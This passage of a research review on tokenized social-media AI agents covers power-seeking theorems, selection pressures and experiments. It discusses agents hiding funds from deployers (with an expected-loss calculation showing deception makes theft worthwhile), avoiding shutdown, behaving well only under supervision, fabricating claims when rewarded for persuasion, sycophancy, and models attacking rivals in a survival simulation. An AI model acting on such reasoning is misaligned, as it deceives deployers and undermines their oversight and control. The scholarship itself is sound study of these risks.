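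Thorstad mainly disputes a third and much stronger claim, that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The worry about popular agents requires only that they seek power in small ways, such as hiding $5,000 from a deployer. But even at that scale, an agent won't necessarily seek power just because it would be useful. A language model told to grow an account has usually had other training as well, for instance to refuse to help with fraud, and the order doesn't erase that training.

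To support the claim that language models weigh several aims at once, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up the research, GPT-4o refused and gave moral reasons. This is fairly weak evidence, because describing the right action in a chat is much easier than acting rightly during weeks of work with a wallet and a target to hit.

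Gallow adds in *Instrumental Divergence* that an agent may not pursue something useful if getting it means giving up something it values more. Being a billionaire might help Gallow pursue his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. To test the thesis, he imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, with randomly chosen desires. In a single choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to favor either one, even if one of them is gathering resources.

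Gallow does find that Sia is biased toward acts that leave less to chance, toward keeping her desires, and toward acts that allow more choices later. The last bias is the k/(k+1) effect again, because the best of several later outcomes tends to beat a single outcome available now. He finds no general bias toward survival or resources.

In his Russian roulette case, the option that offers more later choices also risks death. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Because playing opens up many more sequences of choices, Sia is more likely to choose to play at the start if her desires are picked at random. Similarly, an AI agent might recklessly post something that could get its account banned, because surviving the scandal would open up more stunts. An agent that protects itself from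 shutdown would behave quite differently.

The power theorems also have gaps. Thorstad points out that a tendency to avoid shutdown isn't a tendency to grab resources, and that only the unproved conjecture connects the two. He also shows that the count depends on how the states are modelled. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a closed network of many harmless states, such as counting sheep forever. If Dreamland has nine states where the agent can settle and the outside world has three, then by the k/(k+1) reasoning the best of the twelve is in Dreamland for three quarters of random goals, so most agents should enter and stay. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would see little difference among the nine, then counting states is also a poor guide to whether an agent would accept shutdown.

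Thorstad's last challenge is to the use of random goals. An agent acts on the goal it has, so its behavior doesn't depend on whether most rearrangements of its values would favor staying on. Training doesn't assign values by randomly rearranging them, either. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this challenge when they note that designers usually try to specify a good reward.

The objection removes most of the support that the theorems could give in the case of a popularity goal, since nobody needs to average over random goals when the goal is known. The direct argument still holds, because it doesn't depend on what an agent with a random goal would do. If money and continued operation would increase this agent's popularity, with acceptable downsides and no stronger aim in the way, then the agent has a reason to seek them.

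### When power is worth pursuing

Tarsney replies to Gallow and to earlier work by Thorstad, and defends the part of the thesis he thinks is true. Gallow had objected that if power means an ability to achieve one's ends that requires no sacrifice, it is trivially useful, just as birthday candles are if getting them requires no sacrifice. Tarsney answers that even simple results have consequences, because an agent that gains from having more power may also make sacrifices or take risks to get it.

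He defines a position by the lotteries it offers, meaning the sets of odds over final outcomes that the agent could bring about. He then compares positions in four ways and asks what an agent with random goals would choose:

| The stronger position... | An agent with random goals... |
|---|---|
| offers every lottery the weaker one does, and more | is more likely to choose it |
| lets the agent shift the odds further in every direction | almost certainly chooses it |
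| offers every lottery the weaker one does, and more, after outcomes swap names | is at least as likely to choose it |
| lets the agent shift the odds further in every direction, after outcomes swap names | is more likely to choose it |

Money may come close to the second row, because it helps with many things. But real choices rarely fit exactly, since gaining one option usually means giving up another. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose.

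His proof adapts easily to a social media account that could end up banned, ignored, modestly known or famous. An agent with a protector at the platform can rule out any one of these outcomes, leaving the other three equally likely. An agent with an advertising budget can instead raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. If the agent only wants to avoid a ban, the protector guarantees success, while the budget gives it a 5/6 chance. If only fame counts as success, the protector gives it a 1/3 chance and the budget 1/2. The better resource depends on the popularity goal, so we can't tell from the prediction "it will seek power" whether to look for the agent seeking protection or money.

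The prediction that an agent will seek power becomes much firmer if the agent could get near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly any goal makes such power attractive, and an agent might accept large risks to get it. Tarsney contrasts this with a world of many rivals, where seeking power is dangerous and rules out other good things, such as a quiet private life. Tokenized agents are in the second situation, because the platform can ban them, the deployer can rewrite them, and thousands of other agents compete for the same readers.

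One person can also have power without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that any of them could get any topping just by asking, so they all have absolute power over the pizza at once. Attention is more limited, because a reader can't spend the same hour on two agents. An agent that succeeds in becoming popular will usually take readers from its rivals, even if it doesn't plan to harm them.

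### From optimal policies to trained models

Theorems about optimal policies may not apply to language models, which make many mistakes. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality. It shows that decision-making procedures tend to seek power if they are "retargetable", which roughly means that changing some setting can redirect them from one outcome to another. A language model that follows a prompt seems to be retargetable in this sense, with the prompt as the setting. However, the tendency is again a count over possible settings, and deployers don't pick their prompts at random.

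Krakovna and Kramar address training directly in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). If an agent is trained on likes and never shut down during training, the training data contain no information about the value of shutdown to it. Swapping that value with the value of a state the agent can keep returning to would leave every reward it received in training unchanged. The agent can collect reward from the recurring state many times, but from shutdown only once. If it gives enough weight to future reward, goals that favor avoiding shutdown are therefore common among the goals that fit the training, and the agent may avoid shutdown the first time it has the chance.

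The result depends on the agent having learned some goal that fits its training. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which treats human override as a cost to an agent with almost any goal, acknowledges this limit. It describes power-seeking as proven or measured wherever that is currently possible, namely in idealized policies and small simulated worlds. It leaves open whether the most advanced trained models represent shutdown as a cost at all. It cites a warning from Turner, who led the work on the original theorems, that reward is not what trained policies optimize. An agent trained on likes may have learned to write in a style people like without acquiring the goal of getting likes.

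*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason for more concern. It argues that a policy with broad, misaligned goals would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalize misbehavior. This would earn it high reward, which would reinforce those goals. It would seek power more openly once it detected that training was over. If so, an agent's good behavior under supervision is weak evidence of what it would do later. The paper is about systems far more capable than a typical social media agent, and its argument assumes the broad goals that critics want to see demonstrated.

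For most tokenized agents, popularity appears only in the prompt, not in the model's training, so results about what a model would learn from training on likes don't apply to them. Experiments can test whether a prompt alone has a similar effect, including experiments in which researchers tell a model that they will switch it off.

### Whether an audience keeps the agent in check

A popular agent depends on people who can leave. If those people dislike agents that hide money or resist their deployers, a popularity goal gives the agent a reason to avoid both. The chess robot has no comparable reason to please anyone, so popularity may be one of the safer goals for an agent.

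A calculation shows when this works. Suppose a secret transfer of funds would be worth 10 units to the agent's goal, and the agent's audience is worth 100. If there is a 50% chance that readers find out, and 60% of them would then leave, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 = 30. That is three times the gain, so the agent should leave the money alone. The check is weak for an unknown agent, which has almost no audience to lose, and gets stronger as the agent becomes more popular, as long as the temptations don't grow just as fast.

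Bostrom anticipated this kind of arrangement. He accepts that people might set things up so that acting morally is an agent's best way to reach its goal, but warns that the agent would change its behavior as soon as something else worked better.

Deception is the easiest way to reduce the expected loss. If the agent can hide the transfer well enough to cut the chance of discovery to 10%, the expected loss drops to 6 and the transfer becomes worthwhile. Even readers who look up the agent's public wallet can't tell whether the agent has another. A popularity goal gives the agent a reason to look trustworthy, and when nobody can check, it can do so without giving up the transfer.

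Other income weakens the check if the agent ultimately needs money to keep running. Suppose it starts selling data to companies, so the audience is worth only 30 units to it. At the original odds the expected loss is 9, slightly less than the gain. An agent whose final goal is attention can't replace its readers so easily, but with enough money it can advertise for new ones.

A following can also become entrenched. Readers may stay because their friends are there, and token holders may stay because selling would mean taking a loss. If only 15% of the audience would leave after a scandal, the expected loss is 7.5, and the transfer still benefits the agent even though everyone may find out about it. Loyal followers can also protect the agent from its deployer, even if the agent never seeks that protection. A deployer who collects $2,000 a week in creator fees would lose that income by switching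 the agent off, and might also face angry token holders.

All of these cases assume that the audience disapproves. Some readers may follow an agent because it talks about escaping its creators or getting rich, and token holders may welcome anything that gets the agent into the news. If a public attempt to copy itself to another server would bring in 20% more followers, the agent gains 20 units by being discovered and has no reason to hide the attempt.

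## Evolutionary theory: when do markets favor self-promoting agents?

The instrumental convergence argument applies only to an agent that has a goal and plans how to reach it. Selection can spread self-promotion among agents that have no such goal. Suppose a deployer, as a joke, ends an agent's prompt with an instruction to sign every post with the token's name. The agent becomes popular because it is funny, and thirty other people copy the whole prompt, changing only the names. Thirty more agents now advertise tokens, although none of them seeks fame and none of the copiers planned a campaign.

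One such accident proves little, because self-promoting agents would become the norm only if such accidents happened repeatedly and mostly in the same direction.

### What it takes for agents to evolve

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions for evolution by natural selection, without mentioning genes. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich quote his list. Individuals must differ, the different kinds must survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents who leave many offspring must tend to have offspring who do the same.

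AI agents plainly differ from one another, but it is less obvious what they could inherit. Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026), in *Conversable Complexity*, suggest that agents could inherit system prompts, memory files and configurations, with edits to these acting as mutations. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that inheritance doesn't require ordinary reproduction. It is enough that a deployer studies a successful agent and builds a similar one from scratch.

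| What a new agent receives | How it could carry self-promotion |
|---|---|
| Prompt | An order to mention the token |
| Memory | A record of which boasts got the most replies |
| Code | A timer that posts the price every hour |
| A design imitated from a rival | The rival's loud style, without any of its files |
| Money | No habit at all, but more time online for the habits it already has |

The inheritance described in the memory row has no close parallel in animals. An agent can pass on its whole memory, whereas puppies don't inherit the tricks their parents learned. Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research notes that evolving AI could inherit such acquired traits and also improve by design, without waiting for chance mutations.

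An agent reproduces, in this loose sense, when a person or a program starts another agent like it. One that keeps running counts as leaving one copy. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, list engagement and market performance among the pressures that could determine which agents get copied. They want safety assessments to cover the question "Can this system become a lineage?" as well as how capable the model is.

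Resemblance alone doesn't prove descent, because many agents run on the same few models. If a company releases a more boastful version of its model, every agent built on it may become more boastful in the same week without any selection among agents.

### The Price equation

The Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, splits a change in a population's average into two parts. One part comes from some individuals leaving more copies than others, and the other comes from copies differing from their originals. In symbols:

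Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

Here z is the trait, such as the share of posts that promote the agent's token, and w is the number of copies an agent leaves. A bar means an average over the original population, except that Δz̄ is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive if agents with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. In the last term, Δz is the difference in the trait between an agent and its copies, and E is the average after weighting each agent by its number of copies.

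Take four agents that devote 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of their posts to their tokens, an average of 25%. They leave 0, 1, 1 and 2 copies, so w̄ is 1. If the copies are exact, the next generation promotes its tokens in 20%, 30%, 40% and 40% of posts, and the average is 32.5%. To get the same answer from the equation, multiply each agent's percentage by its number of copies and average the results:

(0 + 20 + 30 + 80)/4 = 32.5

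The covariance is this figure minus the product of the two averages, 1 × 25, which leaves 7.5 percentage points. The last term is zero because copying changed nothing. Promotion has become more common even though no agent promotes itself more than before.

If the quietest agent instead leaves two copies and the loudest leaves none, the next generation is at 10%, 10%, 20% and 30%, and the average falls to 17.5%.

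With so few agents, either result could be luck. If promotion has no effect on copying and the numbers 0, 1, 1 and 2 are assigned to the four agents at random, there are 12 possible arrangements. The average changes by 2.5, 5 or 7.5 points in every arrangement, and one of the 12 produces the full rise to 32.5%. Random changes of that size could easily hide a real advantage for promotion.

In a population of 400 agents with the same mix of habits and copies, luck would typically move the average by only about 0.4 points, so a rise of 7.5 would need another explanation. Agent markets have thousands of members, but they may behave more like the group of four because a handful of agents get most of the attention. If one celebrity's post leads 200 people to copy the same agent, those copies are closer to one lucky event than to 200 independent ones.

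A positive covariance also doesn't show that promotion caused the agents to be copied. The funny agent with the joke in its prompt was copied for its humor, and the advertising was copied with it. Separating the two effects would require comparing equally funny agents with and without the sign-off.

### Christiano's influence-seekers

In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) describes a more troubling kind of selection, which favors patterns that tend to expand their own influence. His examples are organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Once such a pattern appears, it can come to dominate a large system unless competition or deliberate suppression holds it back.

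Machine learning tries out huge numbers of policies and keeps those that score well. Christiano points out that an influence-seeking policy would also score well if it understood its situation, because doing well in training would help it gain influence later. Developers could therefore reward only good work and still end up with an influence-seeking policy.

He doesn't know how often this would happen. He worries because many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while the goal the developers intended is a narrow target. But training changes policies gradually, so it may find one that does roughly the right thing before any policy is sophisticated enough to profit from seeking influence. Overall, he finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers made a serious effort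 to avoid it.

Christiano says the same concern arises when engineers adjust a company by trial and error. This case fits tokenized agents better, because their deployers mostly adjust prompts and tools.

His influence-seekers make themselves useful early on and appear as harmless as possible, so they don't look much like agents that loudly promote a memecoin. On this account, a modest agent with excellent reviews could be more dangerous than a boastful one. Rewarding modesty wouldn't solve the problem, because an influence-seeker would then do best by seeming modest.

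*Fitness-Seekers*, a later work from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, develops a related idea. It defines a "deployment influence seeker" as an AI that wants developers to select it by whatever means, even if it has to give up reward in training. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current models routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing a test's expected answers straight into a program, though it calls this misbehavior "still somewhat incoherent". The misbehavior is evidence that training can make AIs pursue scores, which is not the same as pursuing followers or money.

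In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry repeats an objection from the technology theorist Eric Drexler that also counts against Christiano's picture. Drexler argues that training selects among parameters and procedures, not among whole systems struggling to survive. Boudry adds that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether the deception works. That seems right for an ordinary chatbot, but less clearly so for a tokenized agent that stays online only while people believe its posts and trade its token.

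### Hendrycks on selfish AI

Hendrycks bases a broader argument on the claims that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behavior. By "selfish" he means behavior that helps an AI spread its own information, often at others' expense, whether or not the AI intends this.

Competition connects the two claims, because companies adopt whichever agents perform best and imitate their rivals' successes. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has every option open to an agent that must never break it, plus a few more, so it will do better on the rare occasions when those extra options help. Hendrycks expects less careful developers to gain an advantage even if most developers are careful.

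He lists traits that could help an AI spread, including being useful and merely appearing useful. Gaining resources helps an agent do its creator's work, which encourages people to adopt it. Being hard to switch off also helps, because a company is more likely to switch off an AI that is easy to remove than one that has become part of its daily operations.

This is an argument about what competition could do to future AI. Hendrycks calls his illustrative story speculative and offers no measurements of agents becoming more selfish from one generation to the next.

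### Dog breeders and token buyers

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development could meet Lewontin's conditions. They reply that dog breeding also meets them and has produced many meek, obedient animals. Breeders kill aggressive dogs or keep them from mating, so aggression lowers a dog's chance of leaving offspring. In their view, Hendrycks starts from a definition broad enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that follow only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses.

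A population is domesticated when people control its reproduction, and it "goes feral" when it escapes that control. Domestication doesn't necessarily make an AI safe, because safety depends on what the breeders want, and people have also bred dogs to fight.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, make nearly the same distinction between "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control copying, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without them, but they find breeders less reassuring. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, quotes their warning that even if AI companies select for docility, downstream platforms may select for engagement and virality. He answers that people are still breeding for traits they value, much as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, so any harm comes from the wish for profit and not from blind evolution.

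That answer does little to rule out self-promotion, because if deployers copy whatever gets their tokens traded, the feed fills with advertising whether we call the process breeding or evolution. Boudry also argues that AIs are less likely to all turn out alike if they have many breeders with different tastes, as dogs did. But people wanted dogs for hunting, herding and company, while deployers who live on creator fees all want trading. Their agents could have very different personalities and still all end up promoting tokens.

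The reply is a stronger answer to the concern about power-seeking. A deployer who decides which agents to copy has good reason to drop one that hides money or ignores an order to stop. The deployer's choices may therefore favor agents that promote themselves but also obey orders.

Deployers can select only against faults they can see. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that people will have to judge complex AI by its outward behavior, which limits their ability to test for rare catastrophic failures. Boudry admits some risk here, but points out that dog breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics. Suppose an agent would hide funds only after its wallet held $1 million. A deployer choosing among agents with $500 each can't select against that tendency, because it has never shown. Selection also gives no reason to expect the tendency, which would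 have to come from somewhere else, such as the model's training.

### Agents that pay for their own copies

The breeder's control weakens if an agent's income can pay for copies directly. Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami built a simple version of such an agent in 2022, described in *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024). A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain and can hold money. Each of their contracts carried a "genome", a set of numbers that it turned into a branching picture, which could vary in features such as color and line thickness.

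The contracts sold their pictures as NFTs (blockchain records of ownership) and were paid in Ether, Ethereum's currency. Once a contract had earned enough, it could create an offspring with a slightly altered genome, which changed the offspring's appearance and behavior. A contract whose pictures sold at a high price could afford more offspring, so popular lineages could spread without anyone choosing which contracts to copy.

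People still had to start each step, because an Ethereum contract can't act until an outside account calls it. Masumori and colleagues solved this by having the contract pay callers slightly more than the call cost them. The contract's own program determined what happened next, so callers didn't choose the outcome the way a breeder chooses which animals mate.

The population had reached 225 contracts when the paper was written, all on Rinkeby, a test network whose currency had no market value. Masumori and colleagues confirmed that the system worked but didn't report that any trait had become more common. The contracts contained no language model and couldn't write posts to promote themselves. Buyers, whose purchases paid for new copies, could favor an attractive picture but had no advertising to respond to.

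People on AI forums often extend the idea to agents with language models. They argue that an agent that earns more than it spends can survive and use the surplus to pay for copies, and that copies that differ will compete. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) states the requirements more exactly. Expected income must cover the cost of running the model, tools, servers, transactions and failed attempts. For the lineage to last, new copies must also appear faster than people shut old ones down. For example, if 100 agents start 30 copies in a week and hosting companies remove 20 agents, there are 110 at the end of the week, but if the companies remove 40, there are 90.

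An agent could meet the income requirement more easily with a popular token than with ordinary work. At Pump.fun's 2025 creator fee of 0.3%, an agent that costs $50 a week to run needs about $16,700 of weekly trading to cover that, provided the fee goes to the agent. But the trading has to continue, and most tokens lose their traders quickly. As of April 2026, Qu and colleagues found only limited evidence that agents could support themselves for long in realistic conditions. One agent they describe published over 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week.

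Selection for popularity also depends on who owns the copies' income. Each copy might keep its own wallet, all of them might share one with the developer, or each might pay the developer a kind of tax. Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. With a shared wallet, income from a popular agent can fund copies of an unpopular one. Selection for popularity is then weak unless the developer acts as a breeder again by giving the most money to the highest earners.

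It is technically possible for AI systems to copy themselves without human help. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems did so without explicit instructions, and others in which they broke into computers to make unauthorized copies. They say this ability is not yet a product of evolution but could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

### Editing, borrowing and fashion

Deployers usually edit the agents they copy. Suppose that in the earlier example, where the agent that promotes most leaves two copies, deployers halve the amount of promotion in every copy because readers have complained. The four new agents promote their tokens in 10%, 15%, 20% and 20% of posts, an average of 16.25%. Selection still adds 7.5 percentage points, but editing subtracts 16.25, so promotion becomes less common even though the heaviest promoter left the most copies.

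Editing can also increase promotion. If deployers added advertising to every copy, promotion would rise even if loud and quiet agents were copied equally often. Economic models of what deployers want would then explain the rise better than selection does. Rana and Singh propose that developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and settings. A researcher with these records and a count of each agent's promotional posts could calculate both terms of the equation instead of guessing them.

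Borrowing complicates matters further, because a deployer can combine one agent's jokes, another's trading tool and a third's sales pitch into an agent with no single parent. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens when lineages mix in this way and when engineers replace whole designs at once. Tracking agents may then be less useful than tracking pieces of text. A line such as "always mention the token" could spread through thousands of prompts even as the agents that carried it were replaced.

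Boudry and Friederich think that taking the viewpoint of such a "selfish" idea is useful mainly when people copy without much thought. When people choose carefully, their intentions explain more. It therefore matters a good deal whether deployers read the prompts they copy. A deployer who pastes in a popular template unread may inherit its advertising without knowing it, while one who reads the template and keeps the advertising has made a business decision.

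Tastes can also change before selection has had much effect. After the first round of copying in the original example, the agents promote themselves in 20%, 30%, 40% and 40% of their posts. Suppose readers then tire of advertising. The agent at 20% leaves two copies, the agent at 30% and one of those at 40% leave one each, and the other agent at 40% leaves none. The average drops from 32.5% to 27.5%, which undoes two thirds of the earlier rise. But the agent that promoted itself in only 10% of its posts disappeared in the first round, and it won't return unless somebody writes another like it.

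Recommendation algorithms may make some fashions last. *The sterile society* (2026) argues that AI systems narrow the range of what people see by feeding the most engaging posts and most successful prompts back into the next round. If so, self-promotion that works today could crowd out quieter styles before readers get tired of it. But once nearly all agents promote themselves equally, self-promotion no longer affects which ones get copied.

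### Hoarding money and avoiding shutdown

Selection for attention doesn't automatically favor agents that hoard money, because agents that spend their income on copies can multiply faster. Suppose every agent earns $100 a week beyond its running costs, and a copy costs $100. If an agent and its copies spend everything on more copies, there are 16 of them after four weeks. If they save half their income instead, there are only 4, with $75 each in reserve.

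The agents then earn nothing for a week, and each has a $40 server bill. All 16 spenders shut down unless someone else pays, while the 4 savers stay online. Selection can therefore make keeping reserves more common where income is unreliable, as it usually is for memecoins. This is more worrying if the agents that last longest are those whose deployers can't find or withdraw the money.

Whether agents that avoid shutdown spread depends even more on who copies them. Deployers would probably remove an agent that ignores a stop command. But if an agent pays for its own copies from its income and nobody can easily intervene, ignoring the command lets it keep earning and copying itself. Spore.fun moved partway toward this by letting agents reproduce once their tokens had risen far enough in value.

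## Laboratory experiments: models rewarded for approval or income

Theory doesn't settle whether today's language models behave differently when approval or money is at stake. Some researchers have tested this by training a model on an audience's choices and checking how else its behavior changed. Others have had an unmodified model run a vending machine or control a creature that has to find food on a grid, and watched what it did as money or food ran low.

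### Training on an audience's choices

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over a simulated audience. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from politicians' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each task used 1,024 items for training and 1,024 for testing.

GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter British actor. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and each character chose one. In rejection fine-tuning, El and Zou trained the model only on the message the majority chose and the reasoning that led to it. In text feedback, they also trained it to predict what each character had thought of the two messages. They told the model to be honest in every prompt. On social media, for example, it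 had to write a post "aimed at getting the most likes, while staying faithful to the facts".

The audience preferred the trained models' messages. El and Zou measure this with an excess win rate, the share of contests the trained model wins against its untrained version, minus 50%. Qwen's best result was 7.5 points on social media, so the characters preferred the trained model's posts in 57.5% of contests.

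A stronger model, GPT-4o, then checked every message for harmful content. These are the percentages it flagged, averaged over three runs:

| Flagged messages (%) | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, untrained | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
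| Elections: populism | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

The largest relative rise is in Qwen's disinformation on social media, which increased by 188.6%, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Llama's disinformation fell from about 80 posts to 57 on the same task with the same training.

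GPT-4o flagged a message as disinformation if it contained numbers that weren't in the source. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. That is a bad error in crisis reporting, but this check treats a rounded figure like an invented one and misses any falsehood without a number in it. The two trained models ended up fairly close together, so training may simply have moved both toward the amount of numerical detail that this audience liked.

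The sales check is odder because GPT-4o had to decide whether a pitch recommended, justified or minimized unfair or deceptive business conduct, and a pitch with a made-up detail doesn't literally do that. El and Zou compared each check with human judgments on 20 messages. Four of the checks matched the human judgments on 18 messages, and the check for unsafe encouragement matched on 16. These results are reassuring about obvious cases, but 20 messages can't reveal much about errors on a harm that appears in 2% of texts.

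### What the headline figures compare

El and Zou say in their abstract that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The experiment involved no actual sales, and the 6.3% is an excess win rate. The two figures also come from different training methods, since Llama's win rate is from rejection fine-tuning and its 14.0% rise is from text feedback. With rejection fine-tuning, Llama's misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, which is roughly one extra pitch in 1,024. Even the 14.0% rise is only about three extra pitches in 1,024.

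The election figures come from two different models. The 4.9% gain in votes is from Llama with text feedback, but the rises of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism are from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points in votes. The social media figures all come from one model and method. El and Zou kept the same pairings in the abstract that ICML, a major machine learning conference, listed in 2026.

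The trade-off looks smaller when the figures are matched properly, but it remains. The rate of harm rose in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, method and harm. The result was less consistent when El and Zou repeated everything with an audience of characters defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Only 13 of the 20 rates rose. Populism and misrepresentation increased in every case, but most of the rates for social media harms fell.

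El and Zou also tested the sales pitches on people. Across 49 products, 38 participants compared pitches by the text-feedback version of Llama with pitches by the untrained model, and chose the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). The simulated audience had chosen the trained model's pitches 55.9% of the time, so the gain in appeal carried over well to people. The significance test treats all 925 choices as independent, but each person made about 24 of them, so the test somewhat overstates the certainty. The participants didn't judge honesty, and El and Zou point out that real users, who can draw on outside knowledge, might punish fabrications that simulated users let pass.

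### Was it the approval or the training?

The study lacks a copy of each model trained on messages picked by coin flip, so some of the harm could come from fine-tuning itself. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) shows that this can happen. Models became less truthful after fine-tuning on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and by a similar amount after fine-tuning on an equally large sample of Reddit posts. Without the Reddit comparison, readers could easily have blamed the agents' posts.

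*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the reward. The experiment used 1,221 criminal trials from London's Old Bailey, each with a fixed list of evidence. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and had three turns to persuade a larger model, the juror, to convict. The prosecutor's reward was the change in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Because the evidence is fixed, a fabrication can simply be defined as a claim that nothing on the list supports.

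A stubborn juror started at a 10% probability. Before training, the smaller prosecutor model raised this by an average of 49 percentage points and the larger one by 37. After 100 training steps, both raised it by an average of 86 points. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The smaller model used false information in nearly all trials with the stubborn juror, compared with 73% of trials with a juror who started at 50%. This also happened in conversations about house viewings and nutrition, which weren't part of the training.

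Wei and colleagues then subtracted points whenever the prosecutor used one of 11 misaligned tactics, such as false information or threats. With this penalty, the same kind of training cut the use of those tactics by more than half, but the prosecutor's persuasiveness improved much less. So fine-tuning doesn't always make a model less honest, and its effect depends heavily on which behavior is rewarded. Telling the model which tactics were acceptable, without changing the reward, worked only briefly. Its written reasoning identified which ones were off limits, but it used them anyway.

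When Wei and colleagues asked the prosecutor whether its own invented claims were true, it got worse at recognizing them as false as training went on, which suggests that not all the fabrications were lies. Training it to spot fabrications made it very good at doing so but hardly changed how many it used.

These results support the idea that rewarding popularity in training can change a model's behavior, at least for small models. A model rewarded for an audience's reaction can learn to make things up. But neither study measured self-promotion. The models promoted gadgets and candidates or argued for guilty verdicts, and they weren't rewarded for becoming famous themselves.

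### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 shows the effect of user approval in a real product. OpenAI describes the events in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company finished releasing the update on April 25. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

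The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting flattery. It also suspected that users' ratings favored agreeable answers. Since the changes were released together, the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

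Approval also influenced the decision to release the model. Before launch, some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and followed the users' judgment. A deployer who keeps whichever version of an agent gets the most likes is doing much the same thing.

OpenAI promised to improve its tests and give more weight to experts' impressions. But in a comment quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, former OpenAI employee Ryan Lowe called it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all, because people don't understand all the ways it can go wrong.

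In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Many users protested, some because they had grown attached to the older model, and within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. The model's popularity protected it, though there is no sign that it had tried to protect itself. The April update can't explain the episode, because OpenAI had reversed that update months earlier.

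### Food, poison and a sentence about a game

Experiments on survival need no training, because the threat is in the prompt. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) adapts Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which simple agents gather food on a grid. In this version, eight language models control the agents. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, and gains 50 when it finds food. Agents can also share energy, reproduce, or kill a neighbor and take its energy.

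The prompt explains these rules and sets no goal, but it tells the model that it will "die" if its energy runs out and that it can "attack and kill" others.

In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in half. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3% of trials.

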